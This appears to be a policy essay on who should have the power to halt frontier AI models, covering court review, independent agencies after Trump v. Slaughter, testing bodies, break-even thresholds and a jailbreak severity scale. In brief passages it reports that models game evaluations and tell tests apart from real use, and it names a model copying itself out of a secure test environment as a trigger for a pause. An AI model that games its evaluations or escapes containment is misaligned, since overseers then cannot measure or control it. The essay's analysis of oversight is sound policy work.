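Developers know their models best and can halt them without anyone's permission. OpenAI found the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra before any customer had used it. When developers fail, it is usually by waiting too long, because other people bear much of the damage.

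A cabinet secretary can act just as fast, and voters can punish the President for a bad decision. The Commerce Department got Fable 5 taken offline within hours. The typical failure is using the power to retaliate, as Judge Lin found the Pentagon had done. Wilf-Townsend (2026), in *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation*, warns that officials may also trade favours with a few "national champions" if those companies come to dominate AI.

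A specialist agency can prepare before an emergency. California's DMV, for example, already knew Waymo's system when the company's cars entered closed lanes. But agencies can grow too close to the industry they regulate or lack the staff to challenge it. The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX, and CAISI lost its director after four days.

An independent commission has members who serve fixed terms and usually come from both parties. Congress created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 1974 because the previous agency had both promoted nuclear power and policed its safety. Commissions tend to be slow, and the NRC was hesitant about new technologies for a long time.

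Judges have no stake in either side, but they can be slow. Judge Lin showed that the Pentagon was wrong about who controls a deployed model, while the D.C. Circuit took months to decide the companion case.

Outside auditors can pay their staff more than a government agency does and change their methods faster, but they can be biased toward the clients who choose and pay them. Wilf-Townsend describes a study by the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues in the Indian state of Gujarat, where auditors systematically underreported pollution when the factories chose and paid them. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them fixed fees from a common pool and monitored them better, the reports became more accurate and pollution fell.

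### From Humphrey's Executor to Trump v. Slaughter

For ninety years, the usual way to shield a US regulator from politics was to bar the President from firing its members without a good reason. The Constitution gives the President "the executive Power" but doesn't mention firing subordinates. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court held that the President could dismiss a postmaster without the Senate's consent. Nine years later, *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* created an exception. President Franklin Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), because of his politics. The Court ruled that the law protected Humphrey, reasoning that the FTC helped Congress and the courts and did not use executive power. Congress then created many more commissions whose members had the same protection.

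The Supreme Court ended the exception in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026, the day before Lutnick withdrew the Fable 5 order. Trump had fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, saying their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The Court upheld Slaughter's dismissal and overruled *Humphrey's Executor* by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that an agency uses executive power when it makes binding rules, decides cases against companies or sues them, and that officials who use this power must answer to the President. He argued that independence makes it harder for voters to know whom to blame and often just leaves an agency more dependent on Congress.

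Justice Sonia Sotomayor and two others dissented. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), they objected that the framers never debated removal at the Constitutional Convention, and asked why the Federal Reserve should be exempt. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court had kept for-cause removal protection for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the Federal Reserve's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI commission would lack.

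Congress can still set up an AI commission, but the President could almost certainly fire its members if it had the power to halt models. The decision therefore defeats a popular proposal. Wilf-Townsend writes that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wanted an "independent oversight body" to license AI, and that industry leaders repeatedly endorsed the idea before Congress in 2023.

Commentators disagree about how much it matters that presidents can fire regulators. Tech Policy Press' *The Supreme Court’s Decision in Trump v. Slaughter Is Misguided* points out that presidents could always fire the heads of the EPA and OSHA, and that the EPA still restricted leaded petrol despite strong opposition from industry. In The Regulatory Review's *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (2026), the law professor Jud Mathews argues that nuclear accidents are now more likely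 unless others compensate, because the NRC was already overstretched and the President wants faster reactor licences. Trump had fired one of the NRC's commissioners even before the ruling. An AI agency would resemble the NRC more than the EPA of the 1970s, since it would be new, short of experts and under pressure from a President who wants American companies to move fast.

The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could substitute for commissioners' job protection by requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or a supermajority vote. If three of five commissioners belonged to the President's party, a four-vote rule would give the other party a veto. But the President could then fire that party's two commissioners, as Trump did at the FTC, and the commission could not act. If that commission held the power to halt AI systems, nobody could stop a dangerous model until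 the Senate confirmed replacements.

The ruling leaves more room for an independent body that only tests models. Roberts contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", and wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to assist its own work. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, is one such agency, and the President cannot fire its head. Congress could probably set up a similar body to examine frontier models and publish its findings. That body could not fine a developer that refused access, so it would need the Justice Department or Congress itself to compel cooperation.

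### A judge as the first decision-maker

Courts usually get involved after officials issue an order, but Congress could require officials to ask a judge first. It did so for dangerous workplaces in a 1970 law, under which a judge's order issued without hearing the employer lasts at most five days.

The usual tool is a temporary restraining order, which freezes a situation until the judge can hear both sides properly. Judges apply the four-part test that the Supreme Court set out for preliminary injunctions in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). The applicant must show that:

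- it is likely to win the case
- it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order
- the balance of hardships favours it
- the order is in the public interest.

In *Winter*, environmental groups wanted to restrict the Navy's sonar training off California because sonar can injure whales. The Supreme Court lifted the restrictions it was asked to review, holding that a mere possibility of irreparable harm was not enough to justify them and that the Navy's need for realistic training outweighed the possible harm to whales.

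Under Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, reprinted in the University of Iowa's *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)*, a judge can issue a restraining order before hearing the other side only if someone swears to specific facts showing that irreparable injury will come before the other side can respond. The judge must describe the injury in the order and explain why the other side got no notice. The order expires after 14 days at most, unless the judge extends it once for a similar period or the other side agrees to more. The rest of the rule, in Counsel Stack's *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, lets the other side ask for the order to be lifted on two days' notice and gives the full hearing priority over almost everything else on the judge's calendar.

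Under these rules, an official would have had to swear to what Amazon's technique could do with Fable 5. If a judge had issued an order on 12 June without hearing Anthropic, it would have lapsed on 26 June unless the judge extended it. But the government would probably have failed the first part of the test, because no statute forbade a company to release a model with a flaw in its safeguards. In the hydrogen bomb case, Judge Warren could rely on an Act that authorised injunctions. Congress would have to impose a comparable duty on AI developers before a court could enforce it.

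Mathews doubts that a generalist court would make better safety trade-offs than an untrained President. The record is mixed. Warren could not tell whether the bomb's design was still secret, so he left his order in place. Lin did recognize a technical misunderstanding, but only after Anthropic's executives explained how the military's copies of Claude work. A judge with one afternoon and one side's sworn statement could check little more than whether the officials' account made sense. Even that check would be useful, because officials who must swear to facts are more likely to verify them. The review need not take long, since judges already approve search warrants by telephone at night. Officials can nearly always reach a large AI developer by phone, so the judge could usually hear both sides the same day.

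### One body tests, another orders, a third reviews

Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, argues in *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one* that *Slaughter* should end the search for an apolitical regulator. He proposes that technical bodies measure what models can do and that elected or accountable officials decide how to respond. CAISI would set the methods, accredited private testers would do much of the testing, and Congress, the states and the public could all use the same findings.

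A commenter on the essay asks what would make an administration respect a measurement it dislikes, given that it overrode Anthropic's assessment in June. Freedman's design would not compel it to, but a published finding from a tester with no stake in the company would be harder to dismiss than one from Anthropic, especially in court.

Several American proposals already divide the work, as the EU does between its scientific panel, the Commission and the courts.

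| Proposal | Who tests | Who orders a halt | Who reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | No separate tester | Homeland Security Secretary | D.C. Circuit |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private verifier | Commerce Secretary | Administrative hearing, then federal courts in Washington |
| Anthropic's framework | Independent evaluator | A court, at an agency's request, except in an emergency | Higher courts |
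| OpenAI's plan | CAISI | Nobody | Not applicable |

OpenAI's plan would require CAISI to evaluate each frontier model before release, but would give nobody the power to order a halt or restriction. If CAISI missed a deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The Institute for Security and Technology concludes that the requirement would therefore be only as strong as CAISI's staffing. It adds that, with only about five frontier laboratories, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private testers.

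As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would set transparency rules and also let the Commerce Secretary halt AI models. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a private verifier that finds an "imminent catastrophic risk" would have to refer the model to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, including its use inside the company. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. Every order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. At a fast hearing, the Secretary would bear the burden of justifying the order.

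These rules would supply most of what Lutnick's June letter lacked. Unlike the AI Kill Switch Act, the bill would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. But that limit depends on the reason officials give, so a Secretary who described the same worry as a "diversion risk" might still be able to use export controls.

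However, the verifier would not be fully separate from the Secretary, who would hold the power. The Secretary could act without a referral and, it seems, against the verifier's opinion. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Secretary would also appoint the under secretary who licenses verifiers. The under secretary must revoke a licence in certain cases, such as when they find that new technology has made the verifier's methods obsolete. An administration could use that ground against a verifier whose reports it disliked. The largest developers would hire their own verifiers, as the Gujarat factories did, though the under secretary would have to write rules against conflicts of interest.

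Requiring two bodies to agree before a halt means fewer harmless models are halted but more dangerous ones are missed. Suppose an agency and a verifier each correctly identify 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 10% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. If both must agree, they would halt 64% of dangerous models and 1% of harmless ones, compared with 96% and 19% if either could act alone.

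| Rule | Dangerous models halted | Harmless models halted |
|---|---|---|
| Either body can order a halt | 96% | 19% |
| Both must agree | 64% | 1% |

A law could let either body halt a model for a few days and require both to agree to extend the halt. Most harmless models would then return to use quickly. About a third of the dangerous ones would too if the two bodies learned nothing during the halt, so a short halt is worth having only if they spend it testing. In practice, the two bodies would also make some of the same errors, because both would rely heavily on information from the developer.

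### Regular assessment instead of release-day approval

Helen Toner told Axios that neither industry nor government should have full control. She wants a technically capable agency that engages closely with companies on what they are building, how they test it and how they manage its risks. She also wants outside audits combined with legal liability, and thinks companies should have to make sure they are not taking unreasonable risks. She considers the state laws in California, New York and Illinois a good first step.

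Besides the pressure to launch quickly, she had another reason for proposing to assess each company's best models every quarter. In a newsletter reposted by Encode, an AI advocacy group, she argued that many of the most worrying risks come from how companies use models internally. Barriers to release don't address those risks, and they lengthen the time a company has an advanced model that independent experts cannot examine. She suggested that giving agencies early access could be better than a veto. The government's cybersecurity agency, for instance, could have used early access to Mythos to help infrastructure companies prepare.

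The Hugging Face breach supports her view, since one of the two OpenAI models involved was unreleased. Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues similarly, comparing AI with banking and insurance, where regulators supervise the company because its products change too fast to regulate one by one. The FRONTIER Act would adopt part of this approach. Large developers would normally have to report on the risks of internal use every three months, and verifiers would assess the largest developers at least every six months. Six months is a long interval given how quickly OpenAI caught up with Mythos Preview, though the under secretary could demand an extra assessment at any time.

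Regular assessment works best for hosted models, because officials can restrict them after a bad result. Open-weight models still need a check before publication, even when there is pressure to release them quickly.

### ControlAI's referee and Hadfield's registry

Connor Leahy, who directs ControlAI's work in the United States, wants the government to have the authority even though it currently lacks expertise. He told Axios that in every sport "you have to separate the referee from the team players". His group's main goal is a prohibition on superintelligence, which is stricter than any halting power. Leahy and Alfour call for this prohibition in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation* because they think the risk of human extinction comes from superintelligence.

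Leahy's comparison is persuasive about the companies, but the government is also a player. The Pentagon wanted fewer limits on Claude, and the National Security Agency reportedly used Mythos. An administration could go easy on a developer whose model it depends on, or halt a model partly to win better terms as a customer. Leahy's argument therefore supports keeping the power to halt models away from departments that buy and use them. By that standard, the Commerce Department is a better choice than the Pentagon, although the President directs both.

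The law professor and economist Gillian Hadfield would spread enforcement more widely. In *Building an Off Switch for AI*, a talk she gave soon after OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023, she argued that governments could still stop AI because they control who may take part in markets, and companies invest billions in frontier models expecting to sell access to them. Employers must already check that workers have permission to work, and banks must check who their customers are. The law penalises them if they don't, so the government needs few inspectors.

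Her proposal, developed with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and the publisher Tim O'Reilly, is a national registry of frontier models. To register a model, a developer would confidentially disclose its training, capabilities, safety test results and safeguards. Selling, buying or giving away an unregistered model would be illegal. The registry could halt a dangerous model by removing it, after which customers would have to stop using it and banks would refuse to finance it. The registry could start with disclosure alone and add required tests as its staff learned more.

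Because buyers would be liable too, the registry could affect developers that ignore American or European orders. DeepSeek told Italy's regulator that European privacy law did not apply to it, but an Italian bank could not have made that claim. Deregistering an open-weight model would also make companies stop using it, which an order to its developer cannot do, though people could still run private copies.

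A registry based on sales would be a poor tool for the first hours of an emergency, since thousands of customers would have to learn of the decision and find a replacement. It would also cut off all of them, whether or not their own use was dangerous. The registry would miss the internal risks that worry Toner, because a developer could use a model itself without selling it. It would still need an agency to run it, and after *Slaughter* the President could fire that agency's head.

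## What evidence should be enough to stop a deployment

Testers, officials and judges can divide the work and still have to decide how sure they need to be before they halt a model. They will act too late if they wait for certainty, but acting on every alarm will keep taking harmless systems away from people who use them.

### The break-even rule

Let p be the probability that a model will cause a given harm if it stays available, H the size of that harm, a the share of it that a halt would avert, and C the cost of the halt. On average the halt saves p × a × H and costs C, so it is worthwhile when

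p > C / (a × H).

Officials should halt the model when the probability of harm exceeds the cost of halting (C) divided by the harm the halt would avert (H). The formula C/(C + H) counts C only if the system turns out to be harmless, which suits criminal trials because convicting a guilty person is not a mistake. But customers lose a service even when officials halt a dangerous model, so the break-even rule, C/H, always counts C. The two formulas give similar answers when C is small compared with H.

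Suppose a halt costs $50 million and the harm would be $1 billion.

| Share of the harm a halt would avert | Harm averted | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | $1 billion | 5% |
| 40%, because some attackers would switch to other models | $400 million | 12.5% |
| 5%, because other models offer the same ability | $50 million | 100% |

A risk estimate applies to a particular deployment. *CENTRY* (2026), a paper on estimating AI risk, defines risk as the expected harm over a set period and notes that it can change with the conditions of deployment. It might be right to halt a model that is open to everyone but not the same model when only a hundred vetted companies can use it.

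Estimating p is difficult. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), analysts describe a scenario, such as a type of cyberattack, and use historical frequencies, case studies and expert opinion to estimate how likely it is without AI. They then estimate how much a language model adds to that likelihood. This works less well for a model that escapes human control, because there is no earlier record to start from.

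A rough estimate of p can be enough. If officials think p is between 10% and 15%, they should halt the model in the top row of the table and leave the one in the bottom row alone. Only the middle row requires a better estimate. Officials may therefore learn more by checking what attackers could do with other models than by refining their estimate of p.

### Comparing a model with what is already available

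To estimate a, officials can give the same tasks to other models, as Anthropic did with Amazon's examples from Fable 5. If the other models succeed, halting a single model will probably prevent little harm. It could make things worse, because users may move to foreign or open-weight models. Maldonado points out that American officials can neither fix nor shut down those models.

The comparison assumes that attackers would switch to another model. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief for the Centre for the Governance of AI, questions that assumption. Attackers may not know that another model can help them, or may find it harder to use. They may also do more with two models than with one, since models have different strengths. If 30% of the harm came from attackers who would not switch, the threshold in the example would be about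 17%, even with an equally capable rival available.

The test also suits misuse better than accidents. If two models with the same flaw each have a 1% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is nearly 2%, and halting either one cuts it to 1%. But the benefit of halting a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice depends on how many of its users would move to an equally bad one.

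Small increases in risk can also add up. Suppose officials ignore any model that raises the yearly chance of a major attack by less than half a percentage point, and twenty developers each release one that raises it by 0.4 points. No model crosses the threshold, but the yearly chance rises by eight points. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* traces it to the choice of baseline, which can be either the world before modern AI or the most dangerous models already on sale, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which one they use.

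Officials need both baselines. Comparing a model with its current rivals helps them judge whether halting it alone would achieve anything, and comparing today's risk with the risk before modern AI shows whether the total has become too high. They should also decide how much total risk is too much before they measure it. Established risk management follows that order, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026).

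If every model is equally unsafe, comparing them with each other will clear them all. Suppose five models can each help attackers cause the same $1 billion of harm. Halting one would avert almost nothing, but halting all five would cost $250 million and avert the whole amount, so the threshold for a group halt would be 25%. The comparison is a good argument against singling out one company, but it doesn't rule out an order that covers every company. Such an order would achieve much less if one of the models were open-weight, because attackers could keep their copies.

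The forum post *marginal risk is bs* rejects marginal risk comparisons altogether, calling them an excuse to keep building dangerous systems. Its analogy is a careless virus laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. The analogy works well for accidents. If ten laboratories were equally careless, closing one would cut the monthly risk from 9.6% to 8.6%, so the other nine would not be an excuse to keep it open. The analogy is weaker for misuse, because a determined attacker needs only one source of help.

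Williams and colleagues found that by October 2025 at least six of thirteen developers with published safety policies already referred to the comparison in some way. Anthropic and OpenAI reserved the right to weaken their safeguards if a rival released a comparably dangerous model with weaker ones, though OpenAI promised to announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. An aviation regulator would be unlikely to relax a manufacturer's safety rules because a competitor's planes had crashed more often.

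Companies also know little about each other's unpublished safeguards. A government tester with access to several developers' models could compare them more reliably. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington defence think tank CNAS, recommends that CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak and try it on models from across the industry.

### A short pause and a lasting ban

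The first days of a halt often prevent the most harm, while the cost tends to grow faster later, as customers leave for good and the model goes out of date. Each row in this invented example gives the costs and benefits of that stage alone.

| Stage | Cost | Harm averted if the model is dangerous | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week | $10 million | $400 million | 2.5% |
| Next three months | $150 million | $500 million | 30% |
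| Permanent ban | $900 million | $1.2 billion | 75% |

The last two thresholds match the averages that judges in McCauliff's survey gave for reasonable suspicion and for clear and convincing evidence. A law could therefore require reasonable suspicion to extend a pause and clear and convincing evidence for a permanent ban. No traditional standard is as low as 2.5%, but legislators could get a similar result by letting officials order the first week of a pause on credible evidence of a substantial risk.

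A short pause also gives officials time to test the model. Suppose a credible report leads them to put the chance that a model is dangerous at 10%. They pause it for a week and run a test that catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. If the model passes, the probability falls to 2.4%, and they should lift the pause. If it fails, the probability rises to 47%, which justifies extending the pause for three months but not a ban. Failing a second, independent test of the same accuracy would raise it to 88%. Real tests are rarely independent, so the second result would usually add less.

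Under the low threshold, if officials paused models whenever the chance of danger was just above 2.5%, about 39 of every 40 pauses would affect harmless models. The public and the companies might accept that if pauses were rare and short, especially if the government paid compensation. Officials could also abuse the low standard by repeatedly renewing a one-week order, much as the Interior Department replaced its blocked drilling moratorium with another. Each renewal should therefore require new evidence and a higher standard.

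### Tests, jailbreaks, incidents, audits and whistleblowers

Capability tests are better at showing that a model has a dangerous ability than that it lacks one. If a model writes a working exploit in a test, it has that ability, but if it fails, the testers may have used the wrong prompts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also reports that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed.

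A jailbreak report on its own is weak evidence, because nearly every model can be jailbroken. According to CNAS, the UK's AI Security Institute took only six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* recounts that in June, Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt. If harmless and dangerous models can almost always be jailbroken, finding a jailbreak hardly changes the probability of harm. Officials need to know what the jailbreak lets an attacker do.

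Incidents show what a system does in the real world, but they may come too late, and a clean record can mislead. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. A shuttle with a 10% chance of disaster on every flight would still have a 39% chance of surviving the first nine.

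Auditors can examine what outsiders can't, but they depend on what the company has written down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies about putting dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court. A whistleblower may know about a failed test that never reached the auditor, but may also have seen only part of the evidence or have a grudge. Officials should normally respond by demanding the records and repeating the test. They should halt a model on a whistleblower's account alone only if the account is specific and the danger is immediate.

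### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Shortly after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of a scale for rating jailbreaks that help attackers break into computers. It has been working on the scale with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The rating depends on four criteria:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including other models.
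- Breadth is how many different tasks and targets the same technique works on.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

The sum of the scores sets the level, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). A jailbreak with no capability gain is CJS-0 whatever its other scores. Assessors can raise the level, for example if nobody can fix the flaw soon, but they cannot lower it.

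Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw then would have been rated severe. Today it would be rated CJS-0, because any security scanner can find Log4Shell. By the same reasoning, Amazon's findings would probably be rated very low if Anthropic was right that weaker models could reproduce them. But the scale also has the "boiling frog" problem, since every dangerous model that reaches the market makes the next jailbreak seem less severe.

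Anthropic intends each level to be several times worse than the one below, but doesn't say which level would justify a halt. The break-even rule can identify one. Suppose CJS-1 corresponds to $8 million of harm, each further level is five times worse, and a halt would cost $50 million and avert all the harm. At CJS-1 and CJS-2, a halt would cost more than it could save. At CJS-3, where the harm is $200 million, a halt would be justified if the probability of harm were above 25%. At CJS-4, the threshold would be 5%.

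The scale's main weakness as a legal standard is that companies are writing it to judge their own models. Resilient Cyber compares this to software makers running the system that scores their own vulnerabilities. Its author would prefer a neutral body such as OWASP, a security organisation, to do the work, though he is a founding member of OWASP's similar project. The criteria leave enough room for judgement that a developer could often bring a rating down to CJS-0 by arguing that some existing tool does the same thing. However, the companies' interests don't always coincide. Amazon helped draft the scale, but Amazon's report also set off the case against Fable 5.

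Resilient Cyber also draws a lesson from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates ordinary software flaws and inspired Anthropic's scale. For years US agencies used CVSS scores to decide how quickly to fix flaws, an approach the government has since replaced. The scores don't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or what it exposes. Similarly, a jailbreak of a customer-service chatbot is much less dangerous than the same jailbreak of an agent that can change a company's live systems.

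CNAS would have the government rate jailbreaks instead. The rating would consider how many kinds of request a jailbreak works on, whether it works in long conversations and agent tasks, how dangerous the results are, and how many people could use it. Depending on the rating, the response would range from a patch to identity checks on users to ending public access. This would reduce the conflict of interest, but the government can also be biased, as the Pentagon case suggests. An outside body could write the criteria, and government testers could apply them and publish their scores.

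### Who has to prove what

Evidence about frontier models is often inconclusive, so it matters who bears the burden of proof. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. A government required to prove danger could not have stopped those releases on that evidence, whereas a rule requiring developers to prove safety might have delayed them.

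The second approach is sometimes called affirmative safety. Developers usually try to satisfy it with a safety case, the kind of argument that California requires from robotaxi companies. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) recount in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. They criticise the versions proposed for frontier AI because these mostly argue, once a model is finished, that tests found no serious danger. Aircraft engineers reduce hazards at each stage of the design as well as running test flights. Without such work during design, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document that confirms a decision someone has already made.

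Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, warn that AI can now write a coherent safety case that nobody at the company properly understands, and that executives in a hurry may approve it. They propose that decision-makers should have to show they can explain the argument, predict how the system will behave and say what would change their minds. Barrett and colleagues tried the method on two scenarios but have not yet tested whether it can detect an executive who doesn't understand the safety case.

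Developers can produce the evidence more easily than anyone else, but they are poor judges of when it is sufficient. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored six of twelve developers at 10% or less on showing that their thresholds would keep risk within acceptable limits. *Silent Revision* (2026), which tracks changes to these frameworks, records that one company replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" for models at its high risk level.

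A strict duty to prove safety could block every model, since no test can exclude every danger. A hostile official could also keep demanding more tests as an excuse to block a release. A sensible compromise would require developers to supply test results and a safety case before release, and require the government to show that the evidence justifies a halt. If a company hid or falsified results, the burden of proof would shift to the company. Developers of the most capable open-weight models should bear that burden from the start, because nobody can correct a mistaken release. After the benzene ruling, an agency would probably need Congress to authorise placing the burden on developers.

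### The dispute over evidence-based policy

When Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024, he said that regulation had to rest on empirical evidence. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers argued that year that policies that commit a government heavily should require strong evidence. The investor Martin Casado wanted legislators to wait until they understood what AI adds to the risks of existing computer systems.

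Casper and colleagues reply that too high a standard of evidence favours inaction and protects companies. They note that a cancer doctor urged Congress in 1965 not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and that the fossil-fuel industry's allies later used similar arguments. S. J. Green, former head of research at British American Tobacco, came to regard a demand for scientific proof as "always a formula for inaction and delay". They also note that five of the seventeen researchers had industry ties that their article didn't disclose, which is a reason to read the article carefully but doesn't refute it.

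The tobacco comparison is weaker than it seems because it starts from a danger that turned out to be real. One could also list technologies that critics wrongly feared. The better argument for acting early is that waiting may not produce the evidence, since companies hold most of it and have little reason to share bad news unless the law requires them to.

Casper and colleagues therefore separate rules about what developers may do from rules about how they do it. They accept that limited knowledge can be a reason to postpone a ban, but they think it is a reason to hurry with requirements such as registering models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers, which cost little and produce evidence. Critics worry that such rules will lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the new information persuaded legislators.

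A halt limits what a developer may do, so their argument does not justify a lasting ban when the evidence is weak. A one-week pause is harder to judge because it also restricts the company, but officials could use the week to run tests that produce the missing evidence.

Later work has mostly moved away from waiting for proof of harm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after his veto, counts simulations and adversarial tests as evidence, along with harm that has already happened. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that experts may keep disagreeing until events prove one side right. Bengio and colleagues also warn, however, that acting early can entrench measures that don't work. Giving each measure an expiry date would reduce that danger.

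In *AI Snake Oil*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimating the probability of a catastrophe from human-level AI is meaningless because there is no past data to check the estimate against. If they are right, the break-even rule is unusable for the most extreme risks. But nobody could know that the probability was below 5% either, so their objection doesn't justify leaving a model running. Legislators could avoid relying on a number by listing in advance the test results that would trigger a short pause, such as a model copying itself out of a secure test environment. They would probably find it easier to agree on that list before any particular company stood to lose from it.
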